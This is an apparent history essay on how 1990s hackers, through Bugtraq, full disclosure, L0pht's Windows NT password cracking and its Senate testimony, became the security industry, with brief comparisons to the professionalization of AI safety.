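# How hackers became the cybersecurity industry, and how AI safety compares

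## Hackers, vulnerabilities and professions: the background

Computer security is the work of protecting computers and the information on them from unauthorized use. *Hacking Security*, a short history of the field by Matt Goerzen and Gabriella Coleman, cites analysts who valued the industry at about $170 billion around 2020. Many of the people who built it came from the hacker scene, a loose network of people who explored and broke into computer systems and met through bulletin boards, mailing lists, magazines and conferences. The US Secret Service was searching hackers' homes in 1990, but by the early 2000s Microsoft and other software companies were hiring people from the scene. AI safety, the community and field working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control, has since moved from online forums into AI companies, evaluation groups and government institutes.

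### A badly stored password

If a computer checks logins against a file of passwords, anyone who can read the file has them all. Most systems therefore store a hash of each password, which is the output of a mathematical function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. At login, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file has to guess passwords, hashing each guess and looking for the result in the file.

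How long the guessing takes depends on how the system was designed. Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for businesses in the 1990s, kept an old type of hash so that it could work with earlier products. The old method turned all letters into capitals and split the password into two pieces of seven characters, which it hashed separately. A 14-character password made of letters and digits has 62^14 possible values, about 10^25. With the old method, a thief has to search only 36^7 values, about 78 billion, and can check both halves in a single pass. A desktop computer of the late 1990s could do that in days.

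A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what its owner meant to prevent. An exploit is working code, or a set of instructions, that uses a vulnerability. In March 1997, as Goerzen and Coleman recount in *From subversives to CEOs*, a free-software developer named Jeremy Allison released an exploit called pwdump, which let anyone with administrator access to a Windows NT machine copy its list of password hashes into a file. The vendor is the company or project that makes the product and can issue a fix, known as a patch. Microsoft, the vendor in this case, said publicly that Allison's finding was "not a security flaw" and only showed the importance of protecting administrator accounts.

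Microsoft was partly right, since someone with administrator access already controls that machine. But people reuse passwords, so a list from one machine can open others, and Microsoft was marketing NT as a safer alternative to the rival system Unix. Most of the security community sided with Allison. The two sides largely agreed on the technical facts but disagreed over who was entitled to call them a flaw, a disagreement that recurs throughout the hackers' history.

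### The hacker scene and the law around 1990

Hackers met on bulletin boards, which were home computers that other people dialed into by modem to leave messages and files. The United States had about 4,000 boards in 1985 and perhaps 30,000 by 1990, most of them harmless. On the underground ones, members traded written guides to breaking into particular banks, phone switches and operating systems, and they gained status by knowing something that nobody else knew. By a rough guess from the time, there were 5,000 hackers, of whom a hundred or so could get into a well-protected system. Most were teenagers or students, and most gave it up at about 22.

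Hackers considered it contemptible to want money. They often joked that the computer-crime police were only waiting to leave for well-paid jobs as security consultants, though a fair number of hackers later took such jobs themselves. There was already demand for what hackers knew, but no respectable way to pay them for it. System administrators lurked on the hackers' boards to learn how to protect their users, according to Goerzen and Coleman, and police officers and phone-company security staff subscribed to *2600*, a hacker quarterly in print since 1984.

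On May 8, 1990, about 150 agents carried out 27 search warrants in roughly a dozen American cities and made three arrests. The Secret Service and prosecutors in Arizona called the raids Operation Sundevil. Garry Jenkins, an assistant director of the Secret Service, said that many suspects were "no longer misguided teenagers" but skilled operators breaking the law.

The main federal law, the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986*, was four years old. The Act made it a crime to intentionally enter a federal government computer without authorization, whatever the intruder did there. For most other computers, the intruder also had to either obtain something of value by fraud, or alter or destroy information or lock out legitimate users. The second offense, damage, required at least $1,000 of loss within a year or interference with someone's medical care. Both the fraud and damage offenses carried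 up to five years in prison, or up to ten for a repeat offense. They covered any "Federal interest computer", which included bank and government computers as well as computers in any offense that involved machines in more than one state, as when a teenager in Ohio dialed into a company's machine in Texas. The Act also made it a crime to sell passwords with intent to defraud.

Liability under the Act depended on authorization, which Congress did not fully define. The Act explains what it means to exceed authorized access but not what it means to have none, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers still criticizes this gap in its *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*. Congress exempted only law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so a person who got into a government computer, touched nothing and told the owner about the vulnerability had no exemption. Congress was not inclined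 to loosen the law either. Looking back on the amendments of 1986 and 1994, the Senate Committee on the Judiciary worried about gaps in the law's coverage.

Under the same rule, a break-in is not a crime if the system's owner agrees to it beforehand. An attack that the owner has authorized in order to find weaknesses is called a penetration test. The tester might type exactly what a criminal would, but has a signed contract with the owner. Few people in the scene can have cared about this in 1990, but companies would later pay well for penetration tests.

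### CERT and its advisories

In November 1988 a worm, a program that copies itself, spread through the internet and clogged machines across the country. A jury convicted its author, Cornell graduate student Robert Tappan Morris, under the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in January 1990. The worm also prompted DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to set up the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff took reports of break-ins around the clock and helped the victims. Richard Pethia, who managed the center, told a Senate subcommittee in 1996 that it had handled 132 incidents in 1989 and more than 2,400 in 1995.

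CERT also collected reports of vulnerabilities. Pethia testified that it published nothing about a vulnerability until a repair or workaround existed, unless there was a major threat. The internet engineer Paul Vixie (1994), defending CERT on Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could post vulnerabilities, described the usual sequence: An attacker finds a hole and many others start using it. Eventually a defender notices and tells CERT, which tells the vendors. Some vendors write a patch and others ignore the warning. CERT then announces that the hole exists, without details, and points to the patches and suggested workarounds.

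Critics found the resulting advisories vague and few. CERT received about 35 reports of new vulnerabilities per quarter in 1995, or about 140 for the year, but the list attached to Pethia's testimony has only 18 numbered advisories for that year. Some reports must have been duplicates or trivial, and one advisory could cover several flaws, but CERT evidently left many vulnerabilities unpublished.

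Some advisories were prompt and informative. CERT/CC published *Sendmail Vulnerability* (1993) before any vendor had a complete patch for a hole in the most common mail program. The advisory described what an attacker could do, gave three ways to close the hole, including the line to change in the configuration file, and explained how to look for signs of an attack. It left out how to carry out the attack.

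Those who favored withholding details of new flaws expected intruders to use them before administrators could. Pethia argued that intruders were well connected and shared new methods quickly, while administrators were overworked and often could not keep up. Early incident reports gave him some support, because fuller accounts of new flaws would have done little for most victims. *CERT* (1990), an article in *Bridge*, published by the institute that housed the center, attributes most of the break-ins CERT dealt with to lax password policies and fixes that nobody had installed.

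Vixie's own sequence weakens the argument, because it begins with attackers already using the hole. If that is the normal case, silence mostly keeps defenders from learning about it. Matthew Gream (1994), replying to Vixie, estimated that CERT had known for about 18 months about a program that captured passwords as they crossed a network, and said it had warned the public only once the program's use had "reached plague proportions". Leaving details out of the announcements did little to keep the flaws secret either. James Chacon (1994) wrote to the same list that he had worked out a fair number of the flaws himself, using CERT's announcements as a guide to where to look. That took skill and spare time, so the overworked administrator Pethia described could not do it.

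Two positions grew out of this quarrel. Full disclosure means publishing all details of a vulnerability, often with an exploit, whether or not a patch exists. Coordinated disclosure, which its supporters in the early 2000s called "responsible disclosure", means telling the vendor first and publishing after a patch or an agreed deadline. CERT's early practice resembled coordinated disclosure with no deadline, so a vendor that ignored a report could expect no further contact about it. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would normally publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, but never with an exploit.

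### What makes an occupation a profession

Professionalization is the process by which an activity becomes paid work with recognized skills, entry requirements, rules of conduct and clients. Sociologists long studied it with a checklist of features such as a school, an association, a license and a code of ethics. In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott thought this checklist missed the main feature, control over a kind of work, which he called jurisdiction. An occupation has jurisdiction when other people accept that a type of problem belongs to its members, as illness belongs to doctors. Several occupations usually want the same problems, so one group's gain tends to be another's loss. They press their claims in the workplace, before the public and in law. In Abbott's account, schools, licenses and codes matter because they help a group win and keep jurisdiction.

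Around 1990 hackers had the skill but almost nothing else that makes a profession. Unauthorized entry was an offense, the press portrayed hackers as a menace, and vendors told customers that reported flaws were "theoretical" and that the hackers were the danger. Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Hackers were unusual in that they could diagnose a flaw in Windows as well as anyone, but only Microsoft could treat it. Their influence depended on getting the vendor to act, which is why the right to publish mattered so much to them.

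*Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman's longer study of the 1990s, attributes the hackers' rise to their work in developing norms for publishing vulnerabilities openly and in remaking their public image. The effort to change their image produced the labels still in use: white hats work within the law, black hats outside it, and gray hats at its edge. The study draws on archives and dozens of interviews, and people who benefit from a change tend to remember having caused it. The hackers were also lucky, because the dot-com boom and the security spending that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001 would have created jobs even without their efforts.

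Abbott's account suggests what to ask of any group that makes this passage:

- Who pays? A tester whose income comes from the company under test has a reason to be gentle.
- Who certifies? Reputation among peers, a private exam and a government license let in different people.
- Who may publish? A finding can belong to the person who made it, to the client who paid for it or to the vendor whose product is at fault.
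- Who cannot get in? A criminal record, a missing degree or the wrong friends may be enough to shut someone out.
- What happens to a member who criticizes a client or an employer? A code of conduct is worth little if following it costs people their jobs.

AI safety raises the same questions because it also began as a community of outsiders with its own forums. Critics accused its members of talking mostly to one another in a private vocabulary. Many of them now work for AI companies, meaning developers of frontier models such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or for outside evaluators, organizations that test an AI company's models or practices without being part of the company. Like the hackers before them, outside evaluators can find a fault but can't fix it, because only the company can retrain the model. One large difference is that people who posted about AI risk never faced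 a government operation like the one that sent 150 agents after hackers.

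## Bugtraq and the public campaign against Microsoft, 1993–2002

Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list on November 5, 1993. At first every message went straight to all subscribers, without the vetting that CERT's staff gave each report. Chasin wrote in the welcome message, which Goerzen and Coleman quote, that the list was "not intended to be about cracking systems" but about recognizing security holes and preventing their use.

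### One flaw, two descriptions

The oldest archived posts concern xterm, the program that gave users of Unix workstations a window for typing commands. It could record a session in a log file. On many machines xterm ran with the powers of root, the account that controls everything, so a user could abuse the logging function to create files or change any existing one, and thereby take over the machine. CERT's *xterm Logging Vulnerability* (1993), dated November 11, describes this danger to administrators and tells them how to check whether their copy could log. It also lists four possible remedies and the status of seven suppliers' versions, but does not explain how to carry out the attack.

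Five days later Dave Hayes, who worked on networks at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote to Bugtraq for help. His colleagues used the logging feature, and in *Xterm security hole*, Hayes (1993) asked whether he really had to disable all of it, since he did not understand exactly what the problem was. CERT had partly answered his question by warning that a variation of the flaw would remain if an administrator installed the main public patch and then turned logging back on, but Hayes had no way to test his own machines.

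Peter Shipley, posting from a hacker domain called dis.org, supplied an exploit. His message began "CERT Advisory CA-93:17 can be exploited with" and then gave the method. Brian Bartholomew (1993), of the University of Florida's mathematics department, thanked him for leaving out the "legal noise" and wished that people could drop such posts into an automated testing system. An administrator can run an exploit before and after installing a patch to see whether the hole has closed, but an intruder can run the same exploit.

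From the start, Bugtraq included people with corporate and government jobs as well as members of the underground. The archive index, Bugtraq (1993), lists 34 messages for November 16 to 22, one of them from an employee of the workstation maker Sun. Dave Goldberg, at the government research contractor MITRE, tried the attack and reported that it failed on his system. Shipley, the man with the hacker domain, mentioned in passing that he had tested the flaw at work, at the defense contractor TRW. Bugtraq gave Shipley and a NASA network engineer a place to discuss the same flaw, and other subscribers could check whether Shipley was right.

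The list grew quickly and attracted a lot of chatter. When subscribers discussed moderation in October 1994, Quentin Fennessy (1994), of the semiconductor consortium SEMATECH, objected that urgent fixes would have to wait whenever the moderator was busy or on vacation. In *Message from the moderator*, Chasin (1995) threatened in February to start approving messages one by one. In May he counted 2,500 subscribers and announced that he had removed 43 in two days. On June 5 he made Bugtraq a moderated list, blaming a "ridiculous amount of noise". Moderators later also blocked stolen credit card numbers and exploits with malicious programs hidden in them.

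Bugtraq remained more open than CERT after it became moderated. Its next moderator, who went by the handle Aleph One, still invited exploit programs. His *Usage guidelines for BUGTRAQ* (1996) asked for detailed discussion of security holes, how to exploit them and how to fix them. But the moderator now decided what thousands of people would read, and some subscribers came to resent it. In July 2002, a group that felt Bugtraq had changed for the worse announced an unmoderated rival in *New security mailing list.. full-disclosure* (2002).

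### The argument that hackers won their own legitimacy

Goerzen and Coleman argue that full disclosure and a new public image led to the hackers' rise. The hackers built that image through stunts, work with journalists, and terms such as "white hat" and "black hat".

Full disclosure helped by giving people a public reason for breaking things. Someone who posted a flaw in Unix was helping every administrator who ran it, and could call the work research. Posts also left a record, so some hackers dropped their handles. One told Goerzen and Coleman that he had known early on that he wanted a job in the industry and wanted credit for his work. An employer who could not judge a hacker's character could at least read several years of his posts and the replies from people who had tried his code.

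The interviews and archives behind this account show how particular people got into the security industry better than they show how typical those people were. *Security by Spectacle* (2021), the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk by the two researchers, refers to "a select group of hackers", and hackers who courted reporters also left the most records. Those who looked for security work and failed to find it are harder to trace.

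Adam Shostack, a security specialist who was present for much of this history, thought Goerzen and Coleman had done a great job of capturing it, but he corrected one point. They had written that other communities only later dealt substantially with surveillance and the targeting of activists. Shostack replied that the cypherpunks, who campaigned for private communication and wrote software for it, were working on those dangers in the mid-1990s, and that many of them also belonged to the hacker scene. He called this a nit, but it may matter more than that. If people in the scene were already trying to protect users from governments, then finding flaws for vendors to fix was only one of the things hackers meant by security, and the one companies had most reason to pay for.

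### Pwdump and L0phtCrack

From the mid-1990s hackers concentrated on Microsoft. By 1997 Windows NT took up so much of Bugtraq that a security consultant, Russ Cooper, started a separate list for it. Businesses were buying NT in large numbers, and sales of the server version rose 85 percent in 1996.

Jeremy Allison presented pwdump as a tool for administrators, not as an attack. He worked on Samba, free software that lets a Unix machine serve files to Windows computers, and administrators who ran both systems wanted one set of passwords. On March 25, Allison (1997) offered the program in *NT password -> smbpassword dump utility* as a "handy utility" for copying them across. He also warned users to guard the output closely, because the password hashes it contained could be used in place of passwords on a Windows network.

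Microsoft's reaction was less consistent than its later denial suggests. Lange (1997), in *'Utility tool' can crack user passwords*, a report in the trade paper *EE Times*, writes that Mike Nash, the marketing director for NT Server, acknowledged the flaw and welcomed people testing the product. Nash countered that the attacker needed administrator privileges. Yobie Benjamin, a consultant whom Lange credits as co-author of the code, replied that an attacker could get around this by emailing the administrator a harmless-looking program that copies the passwords and mails them back. On April 9 a government response team, Computer Incident Advisory Capability, sided with the hackers on the disputed word. *Windows NT SAM permission Vulnerability* (1997), its bulletin, attributes the problem to NT's default file permissions and administrator rights.

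Pwdump produced only hashes. Two days after the government bulletin, members of L0pht, a Boston hacker group that later became part of a security consultancy, released L0phtCrack, a program that turned the hashes back into passwords. Because the old Windows hash split each password in two, the program never had to guess more than seven characters at a time. Mudge and Weld (1997), in *L0pht Advisory*, reported a run with 39 characters (the alphabet, the digits, a space, a hyphen and an underscore). A 133-megahertz Pentium tried all 39^7 combinations, about 137 billion, in a little over three days, or roughly half a million guesses per second. If the hash had covered all 14 characters together, the same computer would have needed about a billion years.

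Microsoft had also left out salt, a random value that a system mixes into each password before hashing it. Without salt, an attacker could compare each guess with every hash in the file instead of repeating the search for every user, so cracking the passwords of 500 employees took little more work than cracking those of ten. Short passwords were easy to spot because an empty second half always produced the same hash. NT also stored a newer, stronger hash that distinguished capitals from small letters, but L0phtCrack needed it only for the last step. Once the program knew the letters, it tried every combination of capitals and small letters, which took at most 2^14, or 16,384, attempts.

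Nash advised customers to choose strong passwords. L0pht's Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, told Lange (1997), in *Hackers keep the heat on Windows NT security*, that even "s753@6yz" was no longer good enough. He was right, though the three-day run would have missed that password because @ was not among the 39 characters it tried. NT allowed about 55 characters after converting lowercase letters to capitals. Searching all combinations of those would have taken the same Pentium about a month, so Nash's advice would have slowed an attacker, but not by much for a password that an employee might keep for a year.

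Microsoft released a fix within about five weeks of pwdump. Aleph One (1997) told Bugtraq on May 2, in *Windows NT 4.0 SAM hotfix*, that the fix added strong encryption around the stored hashes. L0pht got around it by attacking network logons instead. When a user logged on to a server, the server sent a number, and the user's computer encrypted that number with the hash and sent back the result. Anyone listening on the network could record both messages and test guesses at their own pace. The designers had again split the secret, this time into three pieces, and the last piece depended on only two unknown bytes, or 65,536 possibilities. L0phtCrack 1.5, released in July, used this method. Attackers no longer needed administrator access, a requirement that had been Microsoft's main defense.

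A further fix for the old hash worked only where every computer ran NT, and few offices had got rid of Windows 95. By then L0pht also had a grievance about credit. Mudge (1997), in *L0phtcrack 1.5*, wrote on July 15 that Microsoft had based a fix on the group's information and that he was waiting to see whether it would give proper credit. Nine days later L0pht (1997) complained on Bugtraq that Microsoft had not, and said this was why people preferred to publish. Credit was most of what a hacker got for reporting a flaw, so a vendor that withheld it gave him little reason to report privately next time.

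### From the Las Vegas dinner to the Gates memo

In July 1997 Microsoft sent several people to Black Hat, a new security conference in Las Vegas. One of them, Paul Leach, who directed NT's architecture, twice interrupted a talk by the hacker Hobbit (Al Walker) to dispute a point about encryption. A former Microsoft programmer, Dominique Brezinski, demonstrated a program called getadmin that gave any local user administrator rights. He also explained how to rewrite it to get past Microsoft's fix.

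Afterward a few Microsoft employees quietly had dinner with Mudge, Hobbit and Benjamin. Benjamin called it a "good first effort". Mudge said he had nearly walked out after seven minutes, and that the company's people "were so not getting it". In public, Microsoft's NT marketing director, Carl Karanan, said, "The hackers do a service." *Microsoft hops in bed with NT hackers* (Thurrott, 1997) called his remarks part of an unheard-of reversal. *Humble pie* (Wallace, 1997), an *EE Times* editorial, took them as an admission that the company had changed both its policy and its attitude. That conclusion was premature, because Karanan worked in marketing and listening to hackers did not commit Microsoft to changing how it wrote Windows.

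The campaign grew louder in 1998, when the Cult of the Dead Cow, a hacker group whose slogan was "Global domination through media saturation", released Back Orifice. Once this program was running on a Windows computer, someone with little skill could control the computer remotely without the owner's knowledge. When Microsoft criticized the release, the group answered with a "morality alert" in which it called the company the vendor of a "digital sieve". Back Orifice was more theatrical than L0phtCrack but a weaker argument, because it mainly showed how much a program could do after someone had got it onto a computer. L0phtCrack had exposed a design mistake that anybody could verify with arithmetic.

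Microsoft became more willing to admit flaws. Nextgov's *Microsoft confirms Windows NT security flaw* (1999) reports that a Microsoft product manager confirmed a flaw that let a malicious program give a user administrator status if it ran while the screensaver was on. But in 2001 the company publicly attacked full disclosure, which the hackers supported. The larger change came in 2002, when Bill Gates told employees in a memo on "trustworthy computing" that security was now the company's highest priority. Three years later, Gates estimated that Microsoft was spending $2 billion a year on security, more than a third of its research budget.

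The company also began to hire its critics. Window Snyder came from the Boston hacker scene and had worked at @stake, the security firm that absorbed L0pht. At Microsoft she hosted BlueHat, a conference where outside hackers attacked the company's products in front of the people who had built them. *"Blue Hat" summit meant to reveal ways of the other side* (Fried, 2005) describes the first one, held in March 2005. Several dozen executives attended on one day and about 400 Windows engineers on the next. During one demonstration, the hackers lured a Windows laptop onto a malicious wireless network, and the room went silent. Matt Thomlinson, whose job was to get engineers to write safer code, said his own lectures had never had that effect.

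HD Moore showed the audience Metasploit, a toolkit for testing systems that included a fair number of working exploits, and some engineers demanded to know why he was releasing it to the public. He left convinced that Microsoft's staff believed what they said about security, but he kept his rule of giving a company 30 days before he published. Noel Anderson, a networking engineer at Microsoft, told Fried that the hackers were professionals, not "disaffected teenagers" in a basement.

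### What the hat labels did

Companies that wanted to hire hackers in the late 1990s had an awkward problem because the skills they needed were the ones used to break into computers. The hat labels helped because they sorted people by conduct, so an employer could hire a hacker without seeming to approve of hacking. Mudge and others met executives and elected officials and promoted the idea of white and gray hats who probed systems to secure them. Newspapers picked up the idea, as in the Los Angeles Times' *A Surprising New Disguise for Computer Hackers*, a profile of L0pht whose full headline ends with the words "White Hats".

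The hat labels were a poor description of what people did. L0phtCrack worked equally well for an administrator checking his users' passwords and for a thief. Granick (2004), who had been a criminal defense lawyer before running a center on internet law at Stanford, called the labels an "awkward taxonomy". Anyone could call himself a white hat, so the label was credible only if his record supported it, and years of signed Bugtraq posts helped establish that record.

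The sorting also left people out, some by choice. In the early 2000s, a loose movement that called itself anti-security held that knowledge of exploits should stay underground. Some of its members broke into white hats' computers so often that, according to Goerzen and Coleman, the victims began to treat being hacked as a rite of passage. The labels were also of little use to the cypherpunks Shostack had in mind, because they showed how far someone would stay within the law but not whom he was trying to protect.

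### How much of the change was the hackers' doing

The hackers probably prompted the small changes. Microsoft released its first password fix 38 days after pwdump came out, and according to Mudge, the later fix drew on L0pht's findings. Microsoft seems to have had little other reason to hurry, since it had kept the old hash for years and at first blamed careless administrators.

The worms Code Red and Nimda probably decided the timing of Microsoft's change of policy in 2002. It came four and a half years after the Las Vegas dinner, but only months after the two worms spread through Microsoft's web server software in 2001. Fried wrote that security had long been a concern at Microsoft but became imperative after several high-profile attacks. Goerzen and Coleman concede that the hackers' early efforts "didn't make much of a dent". Hackers and worms are not entirely separate causes, though,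 because a worm needs a vulnerability that somebody has found, and years of public criticism had prepared customers to blame Microsoft, as well as the worm's author, for the damage.

Hackers found security jobs as money came into the field. L0pht joined @stake in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, so the September 11 attacks can't explain that deal. The attacks do help explain why security work kept growing after the boom collapsed, and why some hackers went to work for the government. Some people with hacking skills had found employers well before the boom or the attacks, as Shipley had at TRW by 1993.

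Goerzen and Coleman's narrower claim still holds up. They write that without the work of the 1990s, it is not clear that hackers would have counted as credible experts when security became a matter of national security. That is plausible, because companies and agencies could also have turned to universities, defense contractors and the vendors' own engineers, a number of whom had been reading Bugtraq since its first weeks. A firmer answer would need a comparison, perhaps with a country where security budgets rose just as fast but hackers had never courted the press. On the available evidence, the worms and the money largely determined when companies hired and how many people they hired, and the hackers' own efforts got them considered for the jobs.

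## L0pht: from hacker group to security consultancy

L0pht, the group behind L0phtCrack, began in 1992 as a storage room. Two Boston hackers who went by Brian Oblivion and Count Zero had filled their apartments with secondhand computers, and their wives, who made hats, were also short of space. The couples rented a loft in the city's South End for the computers and the hats. Members recalled in *We Got to Be Cool About This* (Fisher, 2018) that when the hat business closed, the founders offered the empty half to other hackers who could help with the rent.

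The newcomers included Cris Thomas (Space Rogue), Chris Wysopal (Weld Pond), and Joe Grand (Kingpin), who was still in high school. Mudge joined later. Most of them had day jobs. Wysopal wrote software at Lotus, Thomas worked for the computer chain CompUSA, and several members worked at some point for BBN, an engineering company that had helped build the internet's forerunner. They used handles mainly because they feared their employers would fire them.

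### From rent to salaries

A desk cost $100 a month, or $50 for someone who shared one, according to Timberg's *Washington Post* history of the group, *These hackers warned the Internet would become a security disaster. Nobody listened* (2015). Grand's parents paid his $50. Police had arrested him in 1992, and he told Fisher, in *Microsoft Was Freaking Out* (2018), that his parents chose to support the workshop instead of taking away his computers.

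Members pulled discarded machines out of dumpsters, repaired some and sold them at flea markets. Later they sold T-shirts, kits for decoding pager messages, and email accounts at $10 each. Early on weekday mornings, Space Rogue compiled the Hacker News Network, a page of links to security news. He sold ads on it, one of the first for Russian brides, because the group wanted none on its main site.

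L0phtCrack earned more. Mudge remembered charging about $20 early on, whatever the size of the customer, and thought the entire Air Force had bought a single license. Timberg writes that the group charged $50, then raised the price to $150 and then $500 after learning what security consultants charged to test passwords. One buyer was the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress.

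This paid for the space but not for salaries. Seven salaries of $60,000, for example, would have required sales of 840 copies a year at the top price. Space Rogue told Decipher, a security news site, that once the workshop covered its own costs, members wondered why it could not pay them salaries too, so that they could "just hang out all day and play". Paul Nash, known as Silicosis, said members knew that the major software products were full of flaws and wanted to take them apart full time instead of at night.

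The group had already lost one founder, Count Zero, over its direction. Mudge wanted a cohesive unit working on computer security, and others were tired of visitors sleeping on the couch, so L0pht moved to a new space in Watertown, outside Boston. Count Zero, who had a research job at a hospital and liked L0pht as a loose collective "with no clearly defined purpose", did not go with them. The members had begun to turn their hobby into a business well before any investor asked them to.

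### The Senate hearing of May 19, 1998

Wysopal never found out exactly how the Senate came to invite the group, but he had heard that Richard Clarke, a counterterrorism official at the National Security Council, suggested it. Mudge said in Decipher's *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2018) that he had turned down several approaches because the group was wary of the government. He agreed once officials said they wanted to raise public awareness and offered to go over the questions beforehand. The hackers insisted on using their handles, and committee staff told them that only people in witness protection had testified under false names before.

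*Weak Computer Security in Government* (1998), the printed record of a Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing, lists seven witnesses from L0pht: Mudge, Weld Pond, Kingpin, Space Rogue, Brian Oblivion, John Tan and Stefan von Neumann. All seven had bought suits for the hearing. The chairman, Fred Thompson, said he hoped his grandchildren would not ask who his witnesses had been that day.

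Mudge argued mainly that software makers left out simple protections because selling insecure products was "cheaper" and "easier". They had no legal liability when a product failed, and nobody policed what they said about its security. He asked the senators to hold them liable. Wysopal contrasted software makers with a bicycle lock maker that promised up to $1,000 to a customer whose bike was stolen. A business that lost its online shop to a software flaw could expect at most an apology and a fix in the next release.

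In written answers after the hearing, L0pht said that vendors avoided liability through a license that customers accepted by opening the package, and that stores would not take opened software back. The group proposed a legal duty to warn customers about known vulnerabilities, and an independent laboratory that would test products with access to their source code. It wrote that no "truly disinterested parties" tested software. In a separate complaint about press coverage, it said that the government and the public needed an unbiased source of information, and that a source run for profit or paid for by major organizations would give "a twisted or biased view on the facts".

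In the best-remembered exchange, Thompson asked whether the seven of them could make the internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes. "That is correct," Mudge said. "Actually, one of us with just a few packets." He meant that an attacker could cut the big providers off from one another, so that AT&T's customers could not reach MCI's, and keep them apart while engineers spent days working out what had happened.

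Mudge had found a flaw in the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP, which providers use to tell one another which addresses they can reach. Without those announcements, traffic has no route between providers. The group said in its written statement that it had confirmed such an attack in its own lab. But Space Rogue later said that the vendors already knew about Mudge's flaw and had patched it before the hearing, and that the press had not heard about the fix. Mudge told the senators there were dozens of other methods, and that the providers could block the one he had in mind but would not, because inspecting each packet might add a millisecond and give a competitor an advantage. The general weakness was real, because BGP had no good way to check who was sending an announcement. The 30-minute claim is harder to credit, because nobody ever tried the attack outside a lab.

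It was excellent publicity, though. Conan O'Brien and Rush Limbaugh both mentioned the claim, and it became a Trivial Pursuit question. L0pht complained to the committee, correctly, that journalists had repeated only the sensational phrases, but the group had supplied those phrases. The proposals on liability led to nothing. Thompson told Timberg in 2015 that internet security was hard to fix and offered "no immediate political payoff for anyone".

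The hearing did a good deal for the hackers themselves. Senator John Glenn told them he saw them as the white hats, and Senator Joseph Lieberman compared them to Rachel Carson, who had warned the country about pesticides. Mudge mentioned that he had recently taught courses at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and would soon teach at the National Security Agency. He later said he had lectured to the military and the intelligence agencies without pay, partly so that officials would stop thinking of hackers as the bad guys.

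Glenn asked whether the group was available for hire. Mudge answered that everyone had a day job, that L0pht took consulting work when money ran short, and that many companies were too scared to call. "We end up beating people over the head publicly" to get flaws fixed, he said, which did not endear L0pht to them. Before closing the hearing, Thompson released a GAO report on an authorized break-in at the State Department. The auditors had gained access to sensitive records and could have shut down servers, and the department's staff noticed little of it. The GAO had hired a major accounting firm to help, so the federal government was already paying accountants for the kind of work L0pht did.

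### A test that doubled as a negotiation

L0pht began looking for a buyer or an investor. It came close to a deal with Cambridge Technology Partners, a local consulting company, but Mudge suspected that the company did not understand what it was buying, especially the hardware work of Grand and Brian Oblivion. He proposed a penetration test in which L0pht would attack the company's phones, buildings and network. If the executives did not like what they saw, they would pay about $5,000 and keep the report.

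Grand first tried 1234 as the password on the executives' voicemail, and it opened the mailbox of the vice president who was leading the negotiations with L0pht. In one message the vice president complained that L0pht wanted a Winnebago, which the group had put on its equipment list because hackers drive one in the film *Sneakers*. In another he wondered whether to take the two hardware specialists at all. Mudge said that the group also learned the most the company was willing to pay, turned down lower offers, and then followed the executives' surprised reactions in their voicemail and email.

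The executives worked out what had happened within five minutes of the final presentation and never spoke to L0pht again. Programs that Mudge had planted on their network kept trying to contact L0pht for about a year, and he wrote to the company asking it to switch them off.

Mudge told this as a story about doing things properly, because the company had signed an agreement that allowed the intrusion. The agreement made opening the mailbox legal, but using a client's private messages to bargain against that client is much harder to defend. A company that heard the story would have had good reason to hire the accountants instead. L0pht had the technical skills for penetration testing but no rule about what testers could do with what they learned.

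### The merger with @stake

On January 6, 2000, a new company called @stake announced its launch and its merger with L0pht. Its founders came from the research firm Forrester, the computer maker Compaq and Cambridge Technology Partners. Battery Ventures, a venture capital firm, had invested just over $10 million. That money was starting capital for @stake, not payment for L0pht. Geer (2001), @stake's chief technology officer, wrote in the email *guerrilla.net?* that the company bought only some of L0pht's assets.

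The officer was Dan Geer, who had managed systems development for a well-known computing project at MIT. His arrival helped persuade the hackers to join. Wysopal recalled that L0pht and Geer each sent word through intermediaries that they would join if the other did. Mudge, who became vice president of research and development, told *USA Today* that the group had lacked the management skill to handle everyone who wanted to hire it (Davidson, 2000, *Hackers enter corporate loop*). The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had already hired it.

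The press release described @stake as the industry's only independent provider of security services, and in it Mudge said that "vendor neutrality" would let L0pht stay true to its roots. DeLong (2000), in *Keep an eye on these guys*, forwarded the release to a mailing list and commented that L0pht would never have merged for money alone. @stake still worked for software vendors. Microsoft became one of its largest clients and required it to sign agreements not to disclose what its consultants found.

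L0pht's influence had come from publishing. When a vendor ignored a report, the group posted an advisory and let the press publicize it. Under the agreements, @stake consultants could see more of Microsoft's software than L0pht ever had, but they could tell only Microsoft what they saw.

### Who and what @stake had no place for

In August 2000 a recruiter for @stake's New York office approached Mark Abene, who had been one of the best-known hackers in the country under the name Phiber Optik. He had served ten months in federal prison after a conviction in 1993. Since then he had done penetration tests for an accounting firm and started a small consultancy. @stake withdrew its offer late in the hiring process. Abene said in *@Stake jilts Phiber Optik* (Poulsen, 2000) that the recruiter finally explained that the company had run a background check.

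Abene called this hypocritical for a company whose research chief went by Mudge, and he complained about hackers who had got through their teens unscathed and now felt superior to those who had not. @stake would say only that it checked every new employee. Chris Goggans, an old rival of Abene's who had never been prosecuted, told Poulsen that he would also turn away anyone with a felony conviction, because it affected a security company's liability insurance and its staff's chances of getting clearances for defense work. Insurers and government clients could check a criminal record, but not what someone had done without getting caught.

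Space Rogue thought the industry's rule had changed from "we don't hire hackers" to "we don't hire criminals". The new rule was better for most hackers, but whom it excluded depended partly on luck. Marc Maiffret, who had co-founded the security company eEye, admitted to Poulsen that he had broken into Pentagon computers about three years earlier. He said that an applicant with a record would need to be "twice as good". L0pht's older members had kept Grand at a distance while he was still getting into trouble, and took him in after his arrest. @stake's hiring rules left little room for judging people individually in this way.

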